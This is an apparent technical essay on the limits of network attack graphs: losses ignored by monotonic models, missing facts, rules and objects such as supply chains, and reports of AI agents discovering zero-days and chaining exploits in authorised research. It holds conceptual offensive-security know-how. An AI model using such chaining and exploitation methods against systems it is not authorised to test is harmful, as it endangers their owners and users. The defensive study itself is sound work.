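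Adding the requirement as a negation would make the rule worse, because the rule would then understate the attacker's reach instead of overstating it. In Datalog, "not offline(server)" means that the attacker cannot take the server offline, but the analyst only wants to say that the attacker does not have to. Saha's example of a crash has this problem. Its rules make an attack on a service feasible only if the service has not terminated, and they treat the service as terminated if a buffer overflow against it is possible. They therefore rule out the other attack whenever a crash is possible, even though the attacker could carry out that attack first or never use the overflow.

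Losing earlier access makes no difference in one common kind of model, where an attack is a chain of steps that each need only the most recent gain. Core Security, a company that sells software for automated attack testing, began using such a model commercially in 2010. Hoffmann shows that each attack step in it requires control of one host and gives control of another, while everything else stays fixed. Janse van Rensburg makes the same point about any model in which each exploit has a single precondition: an attacker who has moved on never needs the old condition again, so the analysis can treat it as kept.

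An attacker who controls host 2 in the three-host network can send it commands only through host 1, because the firewall blocks the direct route. If host 1 crashes, the attacker also loses contact with host 2. Control of host 2 therefore depends on continued control of host 1, and a model with single preconditions omits that dependence.

Reordering fails when the step that supplies something the attacker needs also destroys something else the attacker needs. Suppose host 1 holds encrypted customer records that are readable only while its web server is running, because an administrator types in the key each time the server starts. The exploit against the web server gives the attacker control of host 1 and stops the server:

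```
exploit the web server
  needs:    reach(1, web), runs(1, web), flaw(1, web)
  adds:     control(1)
  deletes:  runs(1, web)

read the records
  needs:    control(1), runs(1, web)
  adds:     read(records)
```

The attacker cannot read the records first, because that requires control of host 1, or afterwards, because the server has stopped. If the attacker has no other way into host 1, the records stay unreadable until someone restarts the server, and a cautious administrator will rebuild the machine before doing so. A dependency graph ignores the deletion, so it includes read(records).

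Repeating a step works well when failure is cheap. In the example of Backes and colleagues, an attacker with no limit on attempts keeps trying until the exploit either succeeds or crashes the machine. The chance of eventual success is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01) ≈ 0.98,

so a model that treats success as certain is nearly right. If success and a crash each had a probability of 0.05, the same formula would give 0.5. Repetition also fails against a lockout, where each wrong guess uses up one of a small number of attempts.

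### Steps that need something to be absent

Some attack steps work only when a condition is false. The second part of the 2002 definition forbids writing such a requirement as a negation, but an analyst can often drop or rewrite it. For example, Jha and colleagues' login exploit requires that the intruder not yet have root on the target. An analyst can safely remove this requirement because it only stops the model from repeating a break-in that would gain the intruder nothing.

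Other negations matter. Suppose a step works only if a certain filter on the target is off, and the attacker can sometimes switch the filter off. Plain negation does not capture this. If the fact base lists the filter as on, Datalog has no means of making that fact false later. The remedy is to give the absence a name of its own and treat it as a condition the attacker can gain:

```
filter_off(H)  if  the fact base does not list a filter on H
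filter_off(H)  if  the attacker can switch off the filter on H
attack(H)      if  filter_off(H) and the step's other preconditions hold
```

The first of these rules still uses negation, but only on the fact base, which does not change during the calculation, so the loop stays fast. The rule also reverses the usual effect of an incomplete scan. If the scanner misses a filter, the tool treats it as absent, and the graph may show an attack that the filter would have stopped.

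An analyst can apply the same rewriting to every condition, which at most doubles their number, from 20 to 40 in the earlier example. However, a condition and its opposite can then both hold. Once the attacker can switch the filter off, the dependency graph contains both "the filter is on" and "the filter is off", and a path may use both. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014), which applies planning software to business processes, has an example of the same contradiction. Most actions on a customer's quotation require that nobody has archived it yet. If the software ignores what actions delete, a plan can archive the quotation first and still process it afterward.

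An attack graph that allows such contradictions overstates what the attacker can reach. If the analyst instead leaves the step out because the rules cannot express it, the graph understates what the attacker can reach.

### Methods that keep track of losses

Model checking over whole network states doesn't require either part of the assumption. Each state records everything that is true at that moment, so a service that an exploit has stopped is missing from the next state, and a step may require a condition to be absent. The drawback is the exponential growth already described.

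In 2005, researchers proposed a rule-based method that falls between the two approaches. It represents each attack as a rule that changes the state of the network, so an attack can remove conditions as well as add them. The researchers give algorithms that scale well for a restricted class of rule sets, which they call noninterfering. They also offer optimisations for arbitrary nonmonotonic rule sets, which they describe as efficient in most practical cases. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so these optimisations cannot be fast on every network unless all PSPACE problems can be solved in polynomial time.

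Podder and colleagues use planning software for this problem. In their graph, a node is a host with one combination of its conditions, and an attack step can add conditions to the host or delete them. The full graph is exponential in the number of conditions, but the tool does not have to build it. It translates the network and its vulnerabilities into a standard planning language, and a planner searches for a sequence of steps that reaches the target. *Safety Graph* (2026), on attacks against computer-controlled physical equipment, defines attack steps in almost the same way, with one list of conditions that become true and another of those that become false.

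Still more realistic models also represent what the attacker does not know. In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, the attacker starts with a probability for each possible configuration of the network, learns more by probing it, and may crash a machine by accident. In their experiments, solving the model was infeasible for more than one host, so they solved a separate problem for each host and combined the results. Backes and colleagues later used a simpler model that keeps the chance of a crash but includes the attacker's uncertainty in the success rate of each exploit.

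### Planning methods that ignore deletions

AI planning, the field that develops programs for finding sequences of actions, has long used the same simplification for another purpose. *The FF Planning System* (2011) defines the "relaxation" of a planning problem as the same problem with everything that actions delete ignored. A relaxed plan is a sequence of actions that solves this easier problem. Backes and colleagues point out that an attack graph with only positive preconditions and postconditions is exactly such a relaxation, and that planning researchers use relaxations to guide the search for a solution to the real problem and do not study them for their own sake.

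The calculation is also the same. *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023) describes it as building a graph in alternating layers of facts and actions. For an attack graph, each new layer of facts corresponds to one pass through MulVAL's rules.

*The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) states that any plan for the real problem is also a relaxed plan. The relaxed version never loses a fact, so if both versions start from the same facts and go through the same actions, the relaxed one contains every fact in the real one after each action, and perhaps more. Every action that is possible in the real version is therefore possible in the relaxed one. It follows that if there is no relaxed plan, the real problem has no plan either.

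Ignoring deletions can therefore only overstate what the attacker can achieve with a given set of steps, as long as the preconditions are positive. A finding that no path exists is reliable, but the attacker may not be able to follow a path that appears in the graph. Repairs that block every path in the dependency graph also block every real attack made of the listed steps, although some may be unnecessary.

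The relaxation also gives a lower bound on the length of an attack, because the shortest real plan is also a relaxed plan, so the shortest relaxed plan cannot be longer. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) notes that deciding whether a plan with at most a given number of actions exists is NP-hard even when nothing is ever deleted. Planners therefore approximate the bound. It is no longer hard to compute if it counts rounds of parallel actions, which correspond to passes through the loop.

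A planning program treats the relaxed answer as an estimate, then searches for a sequence of actions that works with the deletions restored. An attack-graph tool such as MulVAL skips that search and reports the relaxed answer as what the attacker can reach.

### Two errors in opposite directions

Let R be the set of conditions the attacker can really reach, and let L be the set reachable with only the listed facts and rules when the model respects every loss. Let D be the set a dependency graph contains, using the same facts and rules but ignoring losses. If the listed facts and rules are correct and no step requires an absence, then

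L ⊆ R and L ⊆ D.

The first relation comes from the closed-world assumption, which can only leave conditions out, and the second comes from attack monotonicity, which can only add extra ones. Together they do not determine how D compares with R, since either set may contain conditions that the other lacks.

The three-host network can show both errors. Suppose the customer records are on host 1, and the attacker cannot read them because the only exploit against host 1 stops the web server. Suppose also that host 2 runs an older version of the remote-login service than host 1, with a flaw that the scanner missed. After taking over host 1, the attacker can use this flaw to take over host 2.

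| Condition | Dependency graph | Real network | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| control(1) | Reachable | Reachable | None |
| read(records) | Reachable | Not reachable | The graph ignores that the exploit stops the web server |
| control(2) | Not reachable | Reachable | The fact base lacks flaw(2, login) |

The graph omits control(2), which the attacker can reach, and includes read(records), which the attacker cannot, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the attacker's reach. Both columns of the table have two reachable conditions, so a security score based on that count would be correct even though two of the three entries differ between the columns and call for different decisions. If the company could not take the web server offline for repair and relied on the graph, it would work on protecting the records, which were already safe, and leave the login service on host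 2 unchanged.

The length of an attack is just as uncertain. A missing edge can make the shortest path in the graph longer than the shortest real attack. An ignored loss can make it shorter, because the real attacker may need extra steps to regain what an exploit destroyed. Correcting one error can also make the overall result less accurate. Suppose attackers can reach a target by a route missing from the graph, while the only route in the graph fails in practice because of a crash. The graph correctly shows that the target is reachable, but by the wrong route. If an analyst models the crash correctly without finding the missing edge, the graph will wrongly show the target as safe.

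## Kinds of edge a graph can be missing

An unmodelled edge is an attack step that works in the real network but that a tool cannot derive from the graph's facts and rules. The gap may be in the facts, the rules or the vocabulary, and closing it can require as little as one extra line or as much as a description of another company's computers. The table sorts unmodelled edges by the correction the model needs. Each row starts from the original three-host network.

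| What is missing | Example | Correction to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A fact under a known rule | The firewall has a forgotten opening from host 0 to host 2's login service | Add link(0, 2, login) |
| An unknown vulnerability of a familiar type | Host 2's login service has a flaw that nobody has found | Add flaw(2, login) |
| A rule | Host 1 stores a password that works on host 2 | Add a rule for logging in with stolen passwords, and a fact for this password |
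| A correct precondition | The model says that a known flaw on host 2 requires an account there, but it does not | Remove the account requirement |
| An object | Host 2 installs updates from a supplier that the model does not name | Add the supplier's server, the facts about it, and a rule for malicious updates |

### Missing facts and unknown vulnerabilities

The forgotten opening lets the attacker connect to host 2's login service without going through host 1. The existing rule for reach(Y, S) produces this edge once somebody enters the permission.

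A scan can recover many missing permissions. *Automatic Configuration Vulnerability Analysis* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2007) describes a Datalog model of access control in Windows XP and a scanner that reads the permissions on a machine's files, services and registry (the database where Windows keeps its settings). The paper reports that in standard installations of commercial software, any user could overwrite 354 program files belonging to IBM's Lotus Notes and 170 belonging to Adobe Illustrator. Someone with an ordinary account could replace one of these files and wait for an administrator to run it, even if the program's code had no errors. The scan took about five minutes on a typical machine, and the Datalog derivation took less than a second.

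An unknown vulnerability needs the same kind of entry as a known one, such as flaw(2, login), and the entry has the same effect in both cases. A better scanner could find a flaw that is already in public catalogues, but finding one that nobody has noticed takes research on the login software itself.

MulVAL also lets an analyst enter a hypothetical flaw by hand. According to *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage*, the analyst specifies the host, the program, the access needed to exploit the flaw and the consequence. This works only for flaws whose effects the rules already cover.

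### Missing rules and wrong preconditions

One more rule would let the three-host model take account of the password stored on host 1:

```
control(Y)  if  control(X) and stores_password(X, Y)
                and reach(Y, login) and runs(Y, login)
```

With this rule and the fact stores_password(1, 2), the fourth pass adds control(2). Without the rule, the fact changes nothing.

Attacks on network protocols can be a large gap in an attack graph. Stan, Bitton and colleagues (2019), in *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols*, point out that standard MulVAL concentrates on software flaws, so it cannot properly represent ARP poisoning. In this attack, someone on a local network sends false address information so that other machines' traffic goes to the wrong place, which can happen even when every program involved is working as designed.

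The extension separately describes the physical connection, the communication between two hosts and the data they exchange, because an attack on the connection can expose the other two. Under one of its rules, an attacker who controls a machine within range of a wireless connection can capture the traffic. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* counts 60 attack rules in this extension, more than twice as many as in the original MulVAL.

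When a precondition is wrong, the rule base describes the step, but the tool treats it as blocked. Suppose the fact base lists a flaw in host 2's login service, and the vulnerability database records an account on host 2 as a requirement for exploiting it. The attacker has no account, so the derivation stops. If the exploit actually works without one, removing the requirement adds control(2) in the fourth pass.

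In a rule base without negation, removing a precondition has the same effect as adding a second, less demanding rule. A wrong precondition is therefore formally a kind of missing rule, but it is easier to look for. An analyst can check whether each precondition in the rule base is necessary, whereas an omitted technique has no entry to check.

MulVAL's rule for remote exploits requires a listed network service, so it treats software without one as unreachable. Log4Shell, a vulnerability found in 2021 in the logging library Log4j, shows how this requirement can fail. Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli note in *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) that a flaw of this kind can give a remote attacker a way into software that was never meant to offer a network service. They add a rule that derives the unintended service from the presence of the vulnerability.

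The firewall in the three-host network raises a similar problem. Stan and colleagues explain that MulVAL's input contains no connection fact where a firewall denies the traffic, so the block looks permanent. Wang and colleagues instead treat the firewall as a host that an attacker might take over, for example through a default password. They keep the blocked connection from host 0 to host 2 in their model because an attacker who controlled the firewall could reopen it.

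### Missing objects and the software supply chain

The supplier's server is host 3. Suppose host 0 can reach host 3's web server, which has a known flaw, and host 2 installs whatever updates host 3 offers. The attacker takes over host 3 in the second pass and host 2 in the third, without using host 1. The firewall does not prevent this because host 2 fetches the updates itself. The original model does not include host 3, so it cannot represent this attack.

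In 2023, attackers reached 3CX, which makes business telephone software, through a supplier and an employee's own computer. According to Soeiro and colleagues, the attackers first broke into a server that distributed software from another company, Trading Technologies, and hid malicious code in a program called X_Trader. A 3CX employee downloaded and ran the program on a personal computer. The attackers then used the employee's remote connection to enter 3CX's systems and tampered with the environment where the company built its desktop application. Customers received properly signed copies that contained malicious code. A graph limited to 3CX's own machines would include neither the distribution server nor the employee's computer.

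Standard MulVAL lacks both the objects and the rules for an attack like this. Soeiro and colleagues add pieces of software, build steps (which turn source code and other inputs into finished programs) and the environments where builds run. The main rules for passing a compromise along the supply chain are, in words:

```
a host is compromised               if  malicious software runs on it
a build environment is compromised  if  its host is compromised
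a build step is compromised         if  its environment is compromised
a piece of software is malicious    if  a compromised build step produced it
```

Software that the last rule marks as malicious can satisfy the first rule on another host, so the derivation can follow a chain of suppliers of any length. Two more rules connect the supply chain to ordinary network attacks. An attacker who gains root on a host compromises it, and the users with accounts on a compromised host are compromised too.

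In one scenario, the attacker exploits two known flaws to gain root on a server that distributes software. The software becomes malicious and compromises a second host, where a build step produces two more malicious programs. Deriving the whole path requires both MulVAL's original rules and the supply-chain rules.

The extension can also supply missing facts about vulnerabilities. If a build step uses a vulnerable library, the rules mark the finished program as vulnerable. This helps when the library's code has become part of the program, so a scanner can no longer find it as a separate file.

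Somebody still has to describe the supply chain, which may be difficult when the software is proprietary. Soeiro and colleagues modelled the 3CX attack after its details were public, so their graph shows that the extended model can represent the attack, but not that 3CX would have thought to list an employee's personal computer beforehand. Size is another constraint, since the tool took 53 seconds for a simulated case with 3,000 hosts and 39,000 pieces of software, but 4 hours and 46 minutes for one with 15,000 hosts and 195,000 pieces of software.

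### Search and discovery

Creative chaining means combining weaknesses that look minor on their own into a serious attack. Suppose each step in a chain a₁, a₂, …, aₙ applies a known rule whose preconditions are in the fact base or among the results of earlier steps. The loop adds the results of a₁ by the first pass, those of a₂ by the second, and those of aₙ by the nth. The graph then already contains the chain, however unusual the combination, and finding it is a search problem. If the tool cannot derive one of the steps, the chain is not in the graph, and finding the missing step counts as discovery.

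Searching a graph can still be difficult, because it may contain hundreds of thousands of paths, some of which fail in practice. An attacker who quickly finds a path that works has an advantage, but everything on that path is already in the graph.

Search can also produce results that nobody knew about. Govindavajhala and Appel based their rules on documentation, conversations with Windows experts and observation of the operating system. The rules describe what a user can do with each kind of permission and do not mention Lotus Notes or Illustrator. The vendors had no earlier reports of most of the faults the tool derived from them. The exceptions were Microsoft's faults and one of Macromedia's, which the companies had fixed before Govindavajhala and Appel reported them.

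The limits they describe show where discovery would still be necessary. The model left out several kinds of Windows object, such as processes and network sockets, which might allow further attacks. It also had no rules for undocumented behaviour or for permissions whose meaning varies between services.

### Two harmless permissions

Kang and Jackson, in *A Model-Based Framework for Security Configuration Analysis*, observe that components configured independently can interact in subtle and undesirable ways. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) gives an example from Amazon's cloud. One permission lets a user start virtual machines, and another lets the user assign a role (a set of permissions) to a service such as a virtual machine. Each has an ordinary use, but a user with both may be able to start a machine with a more powerful role and act through that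 machine.

Suppose the fact base lists both permissions. If the rules only recognise combinations from a list of known dangerous ones, and this pair is not on the list, the tool cannot derive the attack. Finding it is then discovery. The rules could instead describe what each permission does:

```
controls(U, M)   if  can_start(U, M)
has_role(M, R)   if  controls(U, M) and can_assign(U, R)
can_use(U, P)    if  controls(U, M) and has_role(M, R) and grants(R, P)
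```

U is a user, M a machine, R a role and P a permission. A user controls the machines they start, can give those machines any role they are allowed to assign, and can use whatever permissions the role grants. Each rule describes how the cloud normally works, and together they yield the attack in three passes. Finding the attack is now a search problem, although the cloud account and the attacker have not changed.

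Real tools differ in the same way. CloudPEASS compares a user's permissions with a list of known patterns, and *SkyEye* (2025) criticises this method because it can miss a new path through an unfamiliar combination of services. *TAC* (2023) starts from five general mechanisms: an attacker can request extra permissions, use one account to obtain them for another, inherit them from a group, run code under another account's identity, or take over its credentials. Starting a machine with a stronger role fits the fourth mechanism, so a rule for that mechanism could cover it without an entry for this particular pair.

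With a more detailed model, more discoveries can be made by searching the model. In *Model-Based Analysis of Configuration Vulnerabilities*, Ramakrishnan and Sekar (2002) modelled how the file system and privileged programs behave in a simplified Unix system, then checked properties such as whether an ordinary user could overwrite the system's log files. Because the method starts from the system's behaviour rather than a list of exploits, it can find vulnerabilities that nobody has reported.

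If a model contained every instruction in host 2's login program, flaw(2, login) would follow from it, and even an unknown software flaw could be found by searching the model's consequences, though nobody can search an entire network at that level of detail. Whether an attacker has discovered an edge therefore depends on the model as well as the attack, and a claim of discovery is incomplete without the facts and rules that failed to yield the edge.

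### New to the model, the defender or the world

An edge is new to the model if the tool could not derive it before, even if attackers have known about it for years. *Certified Pre-Owned* (Schroeder and Christensen, 2021) described attacks on the certificate service of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers. BloodHound, a tool that maps routes to control of such accounts, had no edges for these attacks until January 2024, two and a half years later. *ADCS Attack Paths in BloodHound* (2024), by the tool's developer SpecterOps, attributes the difficulty of adding them to the complexity of the certificate service.

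BloodHound has since become easier to extend. McKernan (2025), in *BloodHound Community Edition v8 Launches with OpenGraph*, announced a version whose graphs can also include cloud platforms, online software services and individual devices. SpecterOps expects researchers to be able to add new attack paths with basic scripting skills and without major changes to BloodHound's code. This could shorten the delay in adding published attacks, but someone still has to discover each attack first.

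An edge is new to the defender if the people responsible for the network did not know about it. AISI, for example, used AI models to find a misconfiguration in its own cloud environment that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A defender can also know about an edge that the attack-graph model lacks. The administrator who saved host 2's password on host 1 may remember doing so, even though the graph shows no way to use the password.

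An edge is new to the world if nobody had found it before. In May 2025, Yuval Gordon, a security researcher at Akamai, reported that a feature introduced in Windows Server 2025 let attackers take over any user in Active Directory. The attack worked with the default settings, and in 91% of the environments Akamai examined, users outside the domain administrators' group had the necessary permissions. Tenable's *BadSuccessor Dangerous dMSA Permissions* adds that the attack requires at least one domain controller (a server that manages the network's accounts) running Windows Server 2025, and that Microsoft has since patched the vulnerability. A correct list of permissions made before the new server was added would have stayed correct, but some of those permissions now allowed a complete takeover.

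Novelty to the world is the hardest of these claims to establish, because an attacker may have used the same edge earlier without telling anyone. This kind of novelty doesn't affect whether the graph's result is correct. A graph that shows host 2 as safe is equally wrong whether an attacker can take control of the host with a password that the administrator remembers or with a previously unknown flaw. Novelty matters more when judging an attacker's ability, since using a published technique that the graph lacks takes less inventiveness than finding one nobody has described.

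## Evidence that AI agents find edges nobody had modelled

Sommestad and Sandström could identify the break-ins that MulVAL had missed because they compared its predictions with what the attackers did. Researchers who test AI agents on real software and networks have rarely computed an attack graph to compare with what the agents did. Their reports can show that a weakness was new to the defender or to the world, but the reader has to infer which fact, rule or object a graph would have lacked. Most of the evidence also comes from agents that could read a program's source code, and much less from agents that had to explore an unfamiliar network.

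### Misconfigurations in cloud platforms and government code

In 2026, AISI spent two weeks looking for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. A staging copy is a separate version on which engineers test changes. This one held no real data, but it had the same defences and monitoring as the live platform, and the findings applied to both. As AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* explains, the scenario gave the attacker an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine. The attacker's aims were to gain more permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. AISI compared three ways of using AI models:

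| Method | How it worked | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Source-code analysis | A commercial coding agent reviewed the platform's private code | Least to set up, most overall |
| Automated probing | An agent explored the running platform on its own | Engineers had to build the test first |
| Interactive testing | A security researcher directed the model and approved each action | A researcher took part throughout |

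Source-code analysis produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical". An engineer who knew the code found that many of these problems were less serious than labelled, or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate compromises by AISI. In other cases, a safeguard elsewhere in the code already covered the weakness, but the model had not checked for it. Source-code analysis was the easiest method to start, but it took the most human time because only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports.

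Both methods that tested the running platform found a serious fault in its isolation. An ordinary user could combine five independent steps to reach other users' work and data without any action by the victim. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and the whole project used less than £1,000. The larger figure better reflects the cost of the search, since nobody knew beforehand which attempt would succeed, but it excludes two weeks of staff time.

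An attack graph of the platform would have lacked at least one fact, because nobody at AISI knew about the misconfiguration. It may also have lacked a rule for at least one of the five steps. If documented permission rules cover all five, a detailed model with the platform's actual settings would already contain the route, and the agent found it by searching known rules. AISI describes the steps only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule was missing.

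The exercise did not include a comparable team searching the same platform without AI. The attacker also started with legitimate access, so the exercise did not test getting in from outside. The result also does not show that a real attacker would have finished the route unnoticed. AISI's basic alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. A defender who acted on those alerts might have removed the attacker's access.

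The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a similar study of code that nine government organisations had already published. In weekly sessions over a month, teams scanned the code with AI models and reported 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were critical weaknesses that could have let outsiders bypass a login, read data or run their own programs. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

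The total includes some findings that departments already knew about and had other controls against, so it is not a count of new edges. The study does not give the number of new findings. People also did much of the checking. One team passed each code repository through six AI stages, each of which challenged the previous stage's results, and a team member then checked every line of the final output. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then used the models to combine individual findings into attack paths.

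One of the critical findings concerned an automated process attached to the code of an important digital service. An outsider could make the process run code they had chosen, because the usual checks on unknown contributors did not cover that way of starting it. A graph of the service's own hosts might not include the machine that runs such processes. The edge would then be missing because the graph lacked the machine as well as a rule, much as MulVAL lacked build environments until Soeiro and colleagues added them.

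### Zero-day vulnerabilities in supplied source code

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw not yet known to the vendor or the defenders, like the undiscovered one in host 2's login service. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues made an early attempt to have teams of AI agents exploit such flaws. The numbers have grown a great deal since then.

*CyberGym* (2025) is a test built from 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. An agent receives the code and a description of a flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The best agents succeeded about 20% of the time. The work also found 34 zero-day vulnerabilities and 18 cases in which an earlier patch had not fully fixed a flaw. An analyst who trusts an incomplete patch will delete a fact from the attack graph that is still true. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), has 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects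 and tests the whole sequence of finding, demonstrating and repairing a flaw.

The 20% figure is now out of date. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on the company's tests of this ability. Carlini and colleagues therefore turned to zero-days, which also have the advantage that a model cannot have memorised them from its training data.

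In each run, Carlini and colleagues placed a program and its source code in an isolated environment and used a short prompt to essentially ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies of the model then worked on different files, reading the code and running the program to test suspected vulnerabilities. A final copy judged whether each reported vulnerability was real and important. In almost every case, no human helped between the initial prompt and the report.

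One result was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings.

Since then, the programme has expanded to hundreds of open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic publishes running totals, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the counts from May 2026, as compiled by Echo, a software supply-chain company:

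| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models reported a possible vulnerability | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| The project's maintainers received a report | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 97 | 629 |

The confirmation rate is high, but it applies only to the reports that the firms reviewed, about one in six of the November total. Echo argues that the sample reviewed by May was probably not random, so its 90.8% may mostly reflect the best candidates. Anthropic says it prioritizes serious vulnerabilities, which supports this objection. The confirmed vulnerabilities also include some that somebody had already reported, and some that maintainers do not intend to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach.

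The later rows also have limits. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without outside review. The 629 patches are the strongest confirmation, because they show that maintainers thought the flaws worth fixing. But patches take time, so the number of patches is a poor measure of how many other reports are valid. Even counting only patched flaws, Claude models have found several hundred that would have been missing from the fact base of any network running the affected software.

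Other companies report results of the same kind:

- OpenSSL is a widely used encryption library. Its January 2026 security release announced twelve zero-day vulnerabilities, and the company AISLE says its AI system found all of them, in an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026).
- Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser and fixed them all, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. That was more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in version 148.
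- Google's Mandiant division ran a group of AI agents over tens of millions of lines of code for ten months. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports tens of thousands of findings. Twelve had received public catalogue numbers, and about a dozen more were going through disclosure. In one investigation of stolen company code, the agents found over 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days.

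Flaws in a company's private code do not normally get a public catalogue number, so the gap between Mandiant's tens of thousands of findings and its twelve catalogue numbers is not an error rate. The gap does show that a raw count of findings is a poor measure of the number of new edges. The OpenSSL result is easier to interpret because OpenSSL's maintainers published the flaws. AISLE also says it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that received 2025 catalogue numbers. Human researchers could study the same code, so this figure roughly compares AISLE with them, but it does not account for how much effort each side made.

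An edge that an AI agent finds can be new to defenders but already known to attackers. In 2025, Google Cloud announced that Google's Big Sleep agent had helped to identify a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers knew about and were about to use. Techzine reports that Google's threat analysts had seen signs of the attackers' preparations but could not work out which flaw was involved. Big Sleep found it after the analysts had narrowed the search. The agent also found and reproduced all 20 vulnerabilities in its first published batch without human help, according to a Google spokesperson quoted in Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*, though a human expert checked the reports before Google sent them.

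### A comparison with conventional tools

Company reports rarely show whether older tools would have found the same flaws. The best evidence on this comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the final, in August 2025, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours searching open-source programs for flaws without human intervention. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most newly written so that they could not have been in the models' training data. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave.

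Together, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. DARPA puts the share found at 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's closing-ceremony slides, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, give 77% because the total there is 70 known vulnerabilities instead of 63. All these percentages are combined results, so they overstate what any single system found.

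Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later tested how many of the planted flaws an ordinary fuzzer could find. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. The team ran a fuzzer up to three times on each target, for up to six hours per run.

| Language of the program | Planted flaws | Found by the fuzzer | Found only by the contest systems | Found by neither |
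|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

A conventional tool could therefore find more than half of the planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues credit the discovery of the other 22 mainly to the language models in the contest systems. Triggering some of these flaws required input in a complicated file format, and triggering others required conditions that random inputs almost never meet. A model that reads the code can work out what the program expects and write a suitable input.

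The contest still made the search easier than it would be for an attacker. The organisers gave the systems a starting point by supplying the code and small programs that fed inputs into it. For 15 of the 22 flaws, they also identified the recent code change that contained the flaw. Results on planted flaws cannot establish how many unknown ones a system would find in ordinary software, but the systems also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. ARPA-H counted 18 when the contest ended. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects and report that the systems patched 12 of the 25.

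### From a flaw to a usable edge

In the three-host network, a flaw in host 2's login service becomes an attack step only if the attacker can reach host 2 and use the flaw to take control of it. An input that only crashes the service would not add control(2).

Anthropic's report describes several flaws that did not give an attacker control. Carlini and colleagues think a 16-year-old error in the video library FFmpeg would be hard to turn into a working attack. Mythos Preview failed to exploit an error in software that keeps virtual machines separate. It also found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over the network, but several thousand scans produced no working remote attack because of Linux's layered defences.

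Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen examples in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four vulnerabilities to go from an ordinary account on a Linux machine to full administrative control. An attack graph could show each chain as a single edge from an ordinary account to root, so one missing edge may stand for several separate discoveries. With no human help after the initial request, the model also found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and wrote a working attack that gives a remote stranger full control of a machine running its file-sharing service. Once the flaw was in the fact base, MulVAL's rule for remote exploits would cover this step, except for the level of privilege the attack gives.

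Researchers using earlier models needed more human help. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, used general-purpose models to find about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, more than 20 of which have received public catalogue numbers. One flaw had gone undetected through four years of continuous fuzzing and several rounds of code review. An agent identified the code involved, directed a fuzzer toward it, and later worked out the cause of the crash in several hours.

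Turning that flaw into a working attack was harder. The agent spent two days trying to get around one of the kernel's defences and failed. A human expert then found a way past it through an unrelated part of the system and helped choose techniques, and the agent completed the remaining steps. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that complex attacks on a well-defended Linux kernel still need human expertise at critical points. But they used Claude Opus 4.6 for the kernel work, and their conclusion does not hold for Mythos Preview, which wrote attacks against Linux from ordinary accounts without such help.

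In a test on Firefox, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each had 250 attempts to turn known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times. Because the crashes were already known, the test measures skill at exploiting flaws more than at discovering them. It also left out the browser's sandbox, which limits what a compromised page can do, so a success would not by itself give control of a user's computer.

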